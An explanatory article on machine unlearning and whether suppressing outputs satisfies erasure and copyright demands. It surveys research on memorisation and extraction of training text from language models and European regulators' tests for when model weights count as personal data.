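# Output Suppression and the Legal Duty to Erase Data from Trained AI Models

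## What it means for a trained model to forget

Machine unlearning is the branch of computer science that tries to remove particular training data from a trained AI model. Much of the interest in it comes from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, and copyright owners can also demand that a company stop using a work. Developers usually answer such demands with output suppression, meaning any measure that stops a model or product from producing certain content, whether or not the information stays inside the model. Removal, which takes the information or its influence out of the model, is much harder. Whether suppression is good enough depends on what the person asked for and how one defines "forgetting".

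In one hypothetical case, a court convicted a woman of fraud many years ago. Three local news pages reported it, and all three are in the training set of a company's language model. She does not want a chatbot to tell people about the conviction, and she may also want the company to hold no record of it. In a second hypothetical case, a songwriter owns the lyric of a well-known song. The lyric appears many times in the same training set because lyric sites, fan forums and blogs reprint it. The songwriter does not want a chatbot to reproduce the lyric, and may object to its use in training at all.

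### How text becomes weights

A language model consists of code and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the code uses to calculate the model's output. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then changes each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats the process with the next stretch of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model completes it almost at random. After millions of sentences, it favours "right", "around" or "back".

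The larger version of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, according to Swiss AI's download page, *Apertus 70B 2509*. That is more than two hundred tokens for every weight. If the woman's three news pages ran to 500 tokens each, they would make up one ten-billionth of a training set of that size.

A newspaper archive stores each report as a separate record, so an editor can find and delete one without affecting the others. A model has no such record. Training on the sentence about the conviction slightly changed a great many weights, and those same weights also hold what the model learned from other sentences about courts, fraud and people with her surname. The developer can't simply subtract those changes afterwards, because every later step of training started from weights that already included them. *Machine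 Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that there is no clean way to identify and delete a specific, contained piece of information from the weights. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary written for the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that researchers at a roundtable for data protection regulators described information in a model as "tangled up". They warned that trying to unlearn facts about bioweapons may make a model worse at science in general, or even at writing essays.

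Developers draw a stronger conclusion from the same facts. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* describes the company's models as "learning machines, not databases", and OpenAI states that they do not store or retain copies of their training data. This is right about the file format, since no one will find the lyric by searching the weights for its words, but it goes too far as a description of what the weights can reproduce. Gray and Smith point to work from Google DeepMind in which researchers used targeted prompts to get verbatim training text out of a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Memorisation is the storage in the weights of enough information to reproduce a piece of training data exactly or nearly so, and extraction is getting that text out. A lyric that recurs many times is more likely to be memorised than a story that appears on three pages, though repetition is not the only cause.

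### Where the data can sit

People who ask a company to delete their data are rarely thinking specifically about the model's weights, which are only one place the data might be stored.

The training set is the easiest to understand. It is a collection of files, and a developer can delete three pages from it if someone can find them. Finding them can be difficult because training sets are not sorted by person, and people write the same name or address in many ways. Gray and Smith stress that deleting the pages does not change an existing model. It affects only the next model that the developer trains from those files.

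Many products also use a retrieval index, which is a searchable store of documents. When a user asks a question, the software fetches passages from the index and gives them to the model with the question. The pages in the index are collected separately from the training data. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reported that OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search function. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot may therefore still supply the story about the woman through search.

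Information that a developer has removed from one version of a model could return in the next through chat logs. If a neighbour types the story of the conviction into a chatbot, the conversation is stored, and the company may train on it with the user's permission, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), notes that information may also remain in caches and in the long-term memories that AI agents keep about their users. It concludes that evidence of removal from a model does not establish that the whole deployed system has met the request.

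Copies held by other people are the most difficult to deal with. Anyone can download Apertus, including versions saved partway through training, and the developers cannot change those copies. They plan to publish an output filter (software outside the model that checks its answers and blocks some of them) that reflects the deletion requests they receive, and they advise users to download it again every six months. As of July 2026, Swiss AI offered no such filter. Any filter it releases will work only for people who install it. A downloader may promise to delete a copy, but Xu and colleagues note that an outside party's acknowledgement does not give the developer control over that party's data or prove that the data has been deleted.

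Suppression can even lead the company to store the information in a new place, because a filter meant to block statements linking the woman to fraud may need a list containing her name and the word "fraud".

### Three results that share a name

People say a model has forgotten something when it no longer outputs it. They also say this when its weights no longer contain it, so that nobody could extract it even with full access to them. Forgetting can also mean that the model is as if it had never been trained on the data, which concerns the model's history more than any particular fact.

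Only this last sense has a standard mathematical definition. Call the training set $D$ and the data to be unlearned the forget set, $F$. What remains, $D \setminus F$, is the retain set. An unlearning procedure takes the trained model and the forget set and returns a new model. It achieves exact unlearning if

$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D),\, F) \;\sim\; \text{Train}(D \setminus F),$$

where the sign $\sim$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The definition has to compare distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the program presents the texts. Two runs on identical data give different weights, so there is no single correct "model without the three pages" to match. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this goal, or for a version of it that allows the two distributions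 to differ by a stated tolerance. They complain that researchers now use the word for refusals, filters and edited facts as well, and then count a model's failure to give the old answer as success.

The woman's case shows how easily one of the three can occur without the others. Suppose the company installs a filter that blocks any answer containing both her name and the word "fraud". The chatbot stops mentioning the conviction, but its weights are unchanged, and anybody who obtained them could run the model without the filter. Information can also remain in a model after its weights are changed. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a 2026 study of the internals of unlearned models, found that many leading methods appear successful mainly because the model's last stage no longer lines up with internal features that are still there.

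Conversely, a model can output information that its weights do not hold. Suppose the weights hold nothing about the conviction, but the retrieval index still contains one of the news pages. When a user asks about her, the software fetches the page and the model summarises it. A user who pastes the article into the prompt gets the same result. The model can also produce a string that was never in its training data. For example, Cooper and colleagues note that a model trained on other phone numbers may generate a particular one after its developer has deleted every text that contained it.

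Now suppose the company pays to retrain the model without the three pages, which is exact unlearning by definition. Nobody knew that a blog in the retain set had retold the story. The new model was never trained on the three pages, but it still contains the conviction and may still output it. Yoon and colleagues would not call this a failure of unlearning, because the model got the information from data that nobody asked the company to delete, though the woman will disagree.

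For the remaining combination, Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained without permission on worked solutions that another company's model had written for mathematical problems. The developer could make the model unable to reproduce any of those solutions. But if it can still solve hard problems that it could not have solved without that training, the data still influences it in the form of a skill. Their definition would also require removing that skill, to the extent that a model retrained without the solutions would lack it. Many developers would not welcome this requirement. It is the main reason why testing only whether a model can reproduce the old text provides little evidence of forgetting in this sense.

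### What each demand targets

An erasure request, such as the woman might make under Article 17 of the GDPR, on its face covers her personal data everywhere a company holds it. Machine learning researchers often assume that this includes the trained model, but Cooper and colleagues caution that this is still under debate, and the answer depends on legal tests for when weights count as personal data. There is precedent for a milder remedy in a 2019 case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with requests that Google stop listing certain links for searches on a person's name. The remedy was to hide the links from users in EU member states, and Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, a good output filter might largely satisfy an erasure request.

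A copyright takedown targets copies of a work. United States copyright law protects a song's particular words but not its ideas or facts, so a model may explain what the song is about, but printing the second verse can infringe. A version with a few words changed may also infringe, because courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", a judgment that no one has reduced to a formula. A filter that catches only the exact lyric will miss some of these versions, and a broader one will block parodies that the law allows. Courts have divided on the separate questions of whether the copies made during training infringe and whether the weights themselves are a copy.

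People who withdraw consent object to the use of their data. A user who let a company train on her conversations and has since changed her mind wants the company to stop benefiting from them, and she may not care whether the chatbot would ever repeat them. Filtering the chatbot's outputs doesn't stop the company from benefiting. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that output suppression "might not be a relevant remedy" where the complaint is missing consent. They add that she might not object if the model could still infer things about her from data the company had proper consent to use. Her demand comes closest to the definition of exact unlearning.

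### Removal and suppression

Cooper and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, divide methods for making a model forget into removal and suppression. Removal applies to what they call observed information, the data in the training set itself. The standard method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Suppression covers any method that makes an unwanted output less likely without guaranteeing that the data played no part in training. These methods include filters and other software around the model, as well as further training and edits that change its weights.

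That last choice is open to dispute. Participants in the roundtable that Gray and Smith recorded placed approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had not seen certain data, between retraining and suppression because it at least targets the weights. The same reasoning could apply to fact editing, which changes specific weights with the aim of replacing or deleting one association, such as the link between the woman's name and the crime. Only experiments can settle whether these methods remove the information or merely make it harder to reach, and the answer may differ between methods.

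Cooper and colleagues' best-known claim is that removal alone is often neither necessary nor sufficient to control what a model outputs. It is often unnecessary because a working filter will keep the lyric from users without changing the weights. They make an exception for illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse, where removal may be required whatever the model outputs. Their best evidence that removal is often insufficient is an image generator called CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because the licensed pictures include people's own snapshots from places like Disney World.

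Text has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose one page in the retain set reports that the treasurer of a sports club went to prison for fraud, and another, a list of the club's officers, names the woman as treasurer that year. Neither page states that she has a conviction, but a model trained on both may still connect them. Cooper and colleagues call this latent information. A developer cannot delete it directly because no text states it. The developer could widen the forget set to include the officers' list, and then perhaps everything about the club, but each step removes more unrelated knowledge from the model, and there is no obvious place to stop.

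The argument seems right for outputs, but it has much less force against someone who objects to the use of her data. The paper acknowledges this in its first "mismatch" between law and technology, which is that suppression does not replace the removal of training data. In practice, however, the experts at the July 2025 roundtable agreed that most developers relied on suppression filters and that retraining and approximate unlearning were mainly research topics. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* tells users that they may request the removal of certain personal information "from ChatGPT responses", which covers outputs but does not specify what happens to the weights.

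## How training data stays in a model's weights

A person may demand that data be removed from a model's weights when the weights do not contain it. Researchers cannot recover the wording of most training text from a finished model, partly because the weights lack the space to store it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, quote the former head of Stability AI, who described the company's image generator as a hundred terabytes of pictures squeezed into a file of two to four gigabytes, a ratio of at least 25,000 to one. At such a ratio, training mostly keeps general patterns that help to predict many texts or pictures. For some passages, though, the weights keep enough detail to rebuild the exact wording.

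Memorisation in this sense is probabilistic, and Lemley and Cooper compare it to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. If the weights hold the songwriter's lyric, then after the first few words of a line the model gives nearly all the probability to the correct next word, and then to the one after that. Since nobody can find the lyric by inspecting the weights, researchers usually study memorisation through extraction.

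### Why some passages stay

Repetition is the best-supported cause of memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested it by training pairs of models that differed only in whether book passages, biographies and other texts had been inserted into the training data, some once and others up to 256 times. They chose at random which texts to repeat, so they could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of a passage being easy to learn. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so a password that appears once in a small training set leaves a stronger trace than the same password in a larger one. The models could also lose text that appeared only early in training.

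This makes a model somewhat less likely to memorise the three news pages about the woman with the fraud conviction. They are a tiny part of a training set like that of Apertus, which is thirty times larger than the biggest one in the *Hubble* experiments. The lyric is more likely to be memorised because it has been reprinted so often.

Memorisation also generally increases with model size, and larger models tend to memorise the same examples as smaller ones. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compared models from Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that a version with 1.4 billion weights memorised 96% of the examples memorised by a version with 1 billion. The training data contained no duplicate sequences, so repetition cannot explain the overlap. The memorised examples were unusually easy to compress and to predict.

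That finding complicates the idea that models memorise whatever is most distinctive. Predictable text takes little extra space to store, but a model can often produce it without having stored that particular text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) concluded that most of the sequences that passed its extraction test ended in statistically common text and were not memorised. Distinctive text is harder to store, but when a model reproduces fifty tokens of an odd lyric, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

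None of these factors lets a developer predict whether a model will memorise a particular record. *Memory Dial* (2026) confirmed that models memorise frequent sequences more easily, but its training method also increased memorisation of text that appeared only once. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that, in models given extra training on a smaller dataset, how often a personal detail appeared was a poor guide to whether the model had memorised it.

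### One attempt and many

The traditional test for memorization gives a model the opening of a training passage, has it pick the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the continuation matches. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this test undercounts memorization. In one example, a Pythia model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row and second at the 37th, so the test chose the wrong token there and recorded a failure. When the software instead drew each token at random according to its probability, as many products do, the same prompt produced the exact passage 16.2% of the time.

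They proposed measuring that probability directly. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token at step $t$, given everything before it. A single attempt yields a whole continuation of $k$ tokens with probability

$$q = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k .$$

An attempt misses with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent attempts all miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of getting the text at least once is therefore

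$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

The researcher can run the known text through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, without making the $n$ attempts.

Suppose the model gives each of the 50 tokens in the lyric's second verse a probability of 0.99. The probability of printing the whole verse in one attempt is then $q = 0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, and the probability of printing it at least once in three attempts is about 0.94. If the probability per token is 0.90 instead, $q$ falls to about 0.005.

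Now suppose that $q$ is 0.001. An even chance of seeing the text requires $1 - 0.999^n = 0.5$, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.999} \approx 693 .$$

Few users would repeat a prompt 693 times, but if a million users each sent it once, about a thousand of them would get the verse. A risk that looks negligible to one user may therefore still matter to the company.

### What the book measurements found

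*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers chose half the books at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

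They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. The first 50 tokens served as the prompt, and they calculated the probability $q$ of the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if $q$ was at least 0.001, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's score was the share of its characters that fell inside at least one extracted passage.

By this test, most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The large exceptions mainly involved Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. It scored about 96% on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and about 49% on *The Alchemist*. Models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba scored roughly 4% and 6% on *The Alchemist*. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 passed the test for Llama, so its average does not show how much it memorised of particular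 books.

The contrast also holds at stricter thresholds. In the table, "Harry Potter" refers to the book discussed above, and *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Harry Potter, $q \geq 0.01$ | Harry Potter, $q \geq 0.5$ | *Sandman Slim*, $q \geq 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
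| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models had Books3 in their training data, so presence in a training set says very little about whether a model has memorised a book. (Mark Lemley, one of the researchers, formerly represented Meta in Kadrey's case. The team has published its results for every book.)

To test whether these matches could be luck, the researchers ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data had been collected. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of these books, all the remaining passages scored less than a trillionth of the threshold. This makes luck a very poor explanation and suggests that the threshold misses a good deal of memorised text.

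The test supplies half of every window, so a high score does not mean that a user could get the whole book out of the model. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers also prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the first few words of the opening line. It generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case. The result does not settle whether weights that can do this are legally a copy of the book.

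### Newer measurements in 2026

A fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, derived one from a comparison. They paired each of four books in Llama's training data with a newer book by the same author, which the model cannot have seen. They set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave to any passage of the newer book, excluding quotations from older works. If a passage of the older book exceeds that threshold, it is more probable than the author's style and subject alone would explain.

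By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The probability thresholds were very low, between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. At a probability of $10^{-21}$, it would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word.

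The evidence is weaker for passages that barely exceed the threshold, because the threshold is based on the top score from a single comparison book. But with a threshold 100,000 times higher, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* is still 55.6%. The weights seem to contain more than anyone could practically extract, and for this book the difference is large.

The same team found that short matches are weak evidence of memorization. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, exactly reproduced 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles in its training set. It also reproduced about 1.84% of endings from articles written too late to be in that set, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

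Exact matching undercounts extractable text because it misses passages with a changed comma or a swapped word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing for small differences raised the share of Wikipedia sequences counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages had no chance of appearing exactly but a more than 85% chance of appearing almost exactly.

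### Facts about a person

News pages may describe the woman's conviction in different words. One may say that a court convicted her of fraud, another that a jury found her guilty of swindling customers, and a third that she went to prison for fraud. Each version strengthens the association between her name and the crime, so a model might connect the two even if it cannot reproduce a sentence from any of the pages. A test for memorised text would miss that association.

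In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) therefore treats a fact as a link between a person, a property and a value, such as the woman, "convicted of" and "fraud". The test phrases the link in several ways and compares the model's probability for the true value with its probabilities for false ones. It also corrects for what the model would predict for people with similar names, since a French-sounding name alone makes "born in France" a good guess. The association counts as learned if the true value ranks first. Across 200 people and 15 models, associations were stronger for people with a larger presence on the web, and in larger models. They are probably weaker for a private person with three old news stories, though a sample of 200 people cannot establish this for any individual.

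A model can also output a fact that does not appear in its training data. Staufer cites a 2023 experiment in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. In early experiments for *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the speakers' personal traits.

Language models can reproduce exact strings that belong to one person, such as email addresses and phone numbers. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) prompted Pythia models with the text that came just before each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on a network) in their training data. The version with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest version, with 160 million, reproduced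 2.7%. The larger model reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses but less than 5% of the phone numbers.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that results like these show memorisation. Many email addresses contain their owner's name, so a prompt that mentions the name and the employer reveals most of the address. The researchers tested other models in 32 languages and found much lower rates. The largest model reproduced about 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. Most of those successes followed prompts that already contained nearly all of the string, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When the prompt revealed little of the string, the success rate fell almost to zero.

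This objection probably applies to some of the email addresses in the Pythia experiment, which did not control for hints in the prompt. It applies less easily to the IP addresses, since nobody can guess one from a name, although a server log in the prompt might show a similar one. Correcting for hints by excluding every address that resembles its prompt also excludes any of those addresses that the model did memorise. A correct guess also reveals the address, just as recalling it from memory would.

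### When extraction fails

A failed attempt at extraction does not show that the information is absent. The comparison with unseen text limits how often researchers wrongly claim memorisation, but it does not measure how much memorised text they miss. In their 2025 test, for example, Cooper and colleagues found about 12.5% of the novel *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B using prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% in the same weights using prompts of 800 tokens.

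A person who questions a chatbot learns even less, because the company's software may block text that the model would otherwise produce. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that commercial models in everyday use can still reproduce training text almost word for word. So if a company tells the woman that its staff asked about her and the model did not mention fraud, she has learned only how the model responded to those questions. A paraphrase or a longer prompt about the trial might have led the model to mention the conviction. Tests of models after unlearning have the same weakness.

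## When a trained model counts as personal data

The GDPR gives people rights over personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. It does not apply to anonymous information. What the woman with the fraud conviction can demand therefore depends on whether the model's weights are personal data. If they are, her erasure request covers the model. If they are anonymous, the company can leave the model as it is, but her request still covers the three news pages in the training set, the retrieval index, the chat logs and whatever the chatbot outputs about her.

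### The European regulators' test

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which Europe's national regulators agree common positions, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters as mathematical objects. If someone can extract it with means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous. Regulators have to assess this case by case.

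Some models cannot count as anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data. The EDPB's examples are a voice model trained to mimic one person and any model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training set. A general chatbot is harder to classify because its developers expect it to answer questions about presidents and footballers, but do not build it to disclose the woman's conviction.

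Any other model has to meet two conditions to count as anonymous. It must be impossible to extract personal data about people in the training set from the model by reasonable means, and the model's responses to queries must not relate to those people. The EDPB then restates these conditions in terms of likelihood. The chance of extraction, and of a response that relates to someone in the training set, must be "insignificant" for any person whose data the developer used, though the EDPB gives no figure. The test includes probabilistic extraction, so a developer can't pass by running each prompt once, and a chance that is acceptable for a model with twenty users may be too high for one with a million.

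The test is demanding because it applies to "any person", so a low average risk across people does not satisfy it. A model could memorise data about people as unevenly as Llama 3.1 70B memorised books. The EDPB makes the same point about datasets in later draft guidance. If anonymisation fails for some of the people in a dataset, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. Parts of a model are hard to handle separately, so it seems that a model can fall under the GDPR because it holds data about a footballer, even if it holds none about the woman. She would still have to establish that the model contains her own data.

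### What the developer has to show

The developer has to prove that a model is anonymous, and the EDPB lists evidence regulators should look for. Some of this evidence concerns choices made before and during training: which sources the developer excluded, how it filtered out personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. The list also includes audits and reports of code reviews.

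The next step is to test the model against known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, and model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from the model. The file should record who ran each test, when, how and with what result. It should also give the ratio of training data to weights, though a high ratio is weak evidence of whether the model has memorised a particular person's data.

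No item on the list is conclusive. The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence that a model resists only those attacks. For instance, a developer who had tested Llama on *Beloved* with only short prompts would have missed most of what longer prompts extracted.

If a regulator cannot confirm from the documentation that a developer's anonymisation measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the weights contain no personal data. Developers also have much to gain from anonymising a model successfully. Where a company trained a model unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, and that the earlier breach should not affect that operation.

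### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the opinion, the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) had reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models contain no personal data, no matter how their developers trained them.

The HmbBfDI's argument starts from the way software splits text into tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". "Gelogen" becomes "gel" and "ogen", and "gel" could also begin "gelb" ("yellow"). According to the HmbBfDI, the model keeps only such fragments and the mathematical relationships between them. It contrasts these with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers,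 each of which points to one person or to something that belongs to one. A fragment like "ller" does not, and on this view neither does its tendency to follow "Mü". If the weights do not relate to anybody, the means people have of identifying someone from them no longer matter.

The authority also argued, as a fallback, that extraction attacks should not count as a means of identification, because the Court disregards means that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks need expertise and money, and an attacker who wants to tell a memorised fact from a lucky guess has to compare the output with the training data, which developers rarely publish. Breaking through a company's protective measures might also be a crime in Germany.

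Under the HmbBfDI's view, data protection law would not apply to storing a language model on a server, and an organisation could lawfully use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully. The woman could demand erasure of her data from the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but she would have no rights over the model. The HmbBfDI cites a similar view from Denmark's data protection authority, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report that contains conclusions drawn from personal data but none of the data.

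The argument that individual tokens relate to nobody applies equally to letters of the alphabet, yet a sentence made of letters can relate to a person. The relevant test is whether the model's weights determine the order of the tokens, as they do for memorised text. The EDPB likewise holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the link and only software can reveal it. The HmbBfDI's description does fit most training text.

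The argument about effort was stronger, and part of it still holds. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the evidence for extracting personal details is weaker than the evidence for extracting books. The EDPB accepts in its 2026 draft guidance that a technique fails if it guesses everyone's salary, gets one right and leaves the attacker unable to tell which. But secrecy about the training data does not help the developer, because the developer has that data and the GDPR counts the means available to the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data). Someone without the training data may also be able to confirm an output, as when a neighbour hears about the conviction from a chatbot and checks it in a newspaper archive.

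Other German regulators did not follow Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority wrote in October 2024 that numbers that encode data can identify a person, so providers must assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output (A&O Shearman, *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*). When it opened a consultation, the federal authority (BfDI, 2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

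### Personal for one organisation, anonymous for another

The same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

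According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the Board put out for consultation in July, the case shows that anonymity depends on the position of whoever holds the information. Coded comments may therefore be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the writers, but the sender still has its own duties. The agency could identify the writers when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

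Sharing data can also make it personal. If a company is reasonably likely to transfer data to a third party, and nobody can rule out that the third party has the means to identify people, the EDPB treats the data as personal for the transfer and the recipient. The data then indirectly becomes personal for the sender too. A small firm that doesn't know how to extract anything from a model's weights might consider them anonymous while it keeps them on its own server, but not if it posts them online for download.

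### Three criteria for anonymous data

The draft also replaces the criteria that European regulators had used since 2014. The holder of the data may safely treat it as anonymous if it passes all three:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes belonging to a single individual.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a person's record with information about the same person elsewhere.
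- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

Data that fails one test is not automatically personal, but the holder must then examine whether the failure lets anyone single out a person.

Isolation and linkage mainly concern data arranged in records, such as a table of patients, and a model doesn't store data in rows. The EDPB discusses AI models under No Inference, as data aggregated into correlations. It is concerned that a user could prompt a model with what they already know about a person and learn something new about that person.

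A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable individual. To be meaningful, it must be able to affect that person's rights or interests, and it must rely on the data in question rather than general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, someone infers from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man named Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement is not. Similarly, a chatbot's answer about the woman can be personal data even if the weights contain no information about her.

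The EDPB proposes a comparison to separate the two situations. Let $D$ be the original data and $A$ the process, here training, that turns it into the supposedly anonymous product. Let $D'$ be the same data without anything that relates to the woman. A conclusion about her that follows equally well from $A(D)$ and $A(D')$ comes from the population at large, while one that follows only from $A(D)$ relies on her data. Suppose that, given a prompt with her name and the words "was convicted of", the model trained on $D$ gives "fraud" a probability of 0.4 and the model trained on $D'$ gives it 0.03. Apart from random variation between training runs, the difference must come from data about her, so the model trained on $D$ fails the criterion.

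The definition of exact unlearning uses almost the same comparison, but the forget set may contain only the three news pages, while $D'$ also lacks the blog that retold the story. A company could therefore exactly unlearn the three pages and still have a model that is not anonymous with respect to her.

Almost no developer will retrain a model with 70 billion weights to settle one person's status. The EDPB prefers tracing how the model reaches the conclusion, but large models are usually too opaque for this. As a last resort, the developer can show that general knowledge would lead to the same conclusion. Staufer's test comes close to showing this by correcting for what a model would predict about people with similar names, and it costs far less than retraining.

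The draft also treats membership in the training set as a possible inference in its own right. Learning that three news pages were in a training set reveals little about the woman, but if a model was trained on a clinic's patient records, learning that someone's file was among them reveals that the person was a patient there.

### Whether a filter can change the answer

If the status of information depends on who holds it, a developer could argue that the weights are anonymous for a chatbot user who can only type prompts, because a filter that blocks the woman's name together with "fraud" leaves that user no reasonable way to find out about the conviction. The weights would still be personal data for an engineer who holds the file and can run it without the filter.

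This is a plausible reading of *EDPS v SRB*, but it doesn't help the developer, because the woman addresses her request to the developer, who holds the file. The EDPB states that a controller who has made data anonymous only for its recipients must still treat the data as personal. Its draft adds that access restrictions can support a claim of anonymity but are not enough alone. The 2024 opinion had already dealt with filters more directly. It states that an assessment should consider direct access to the model, and that output controls may make queries less revealing without reducing the risk of direct extraction. A filter can therefore help a developer meet the condition about outputs, but not the one about extraction.

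How a developer releases a model affects how much the developer has to prove. The EDPB accepts that regulators may demand less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for one open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods. The draft guidelines cite a case in which the Court of Justice assessed a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because an institution had published it for the press. By analogy, the developers of Apertus would have to consider the most capable people who download the model. A licence that forbids extraction would not count as a legal prohibition, because the EDPB gives contracts only a supporting role.

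A company has a better argument if it keeps the weights on a secure server, where outsiders have no ordinary access to them. The EDPB still expects the company to consider leaks, human error and hackers. It also says that most known identification techniques are cheap enough to use, and that AI agents will probably make them cheaper. A model that was anonymous at release can become personal data later, even if its weights don't change.

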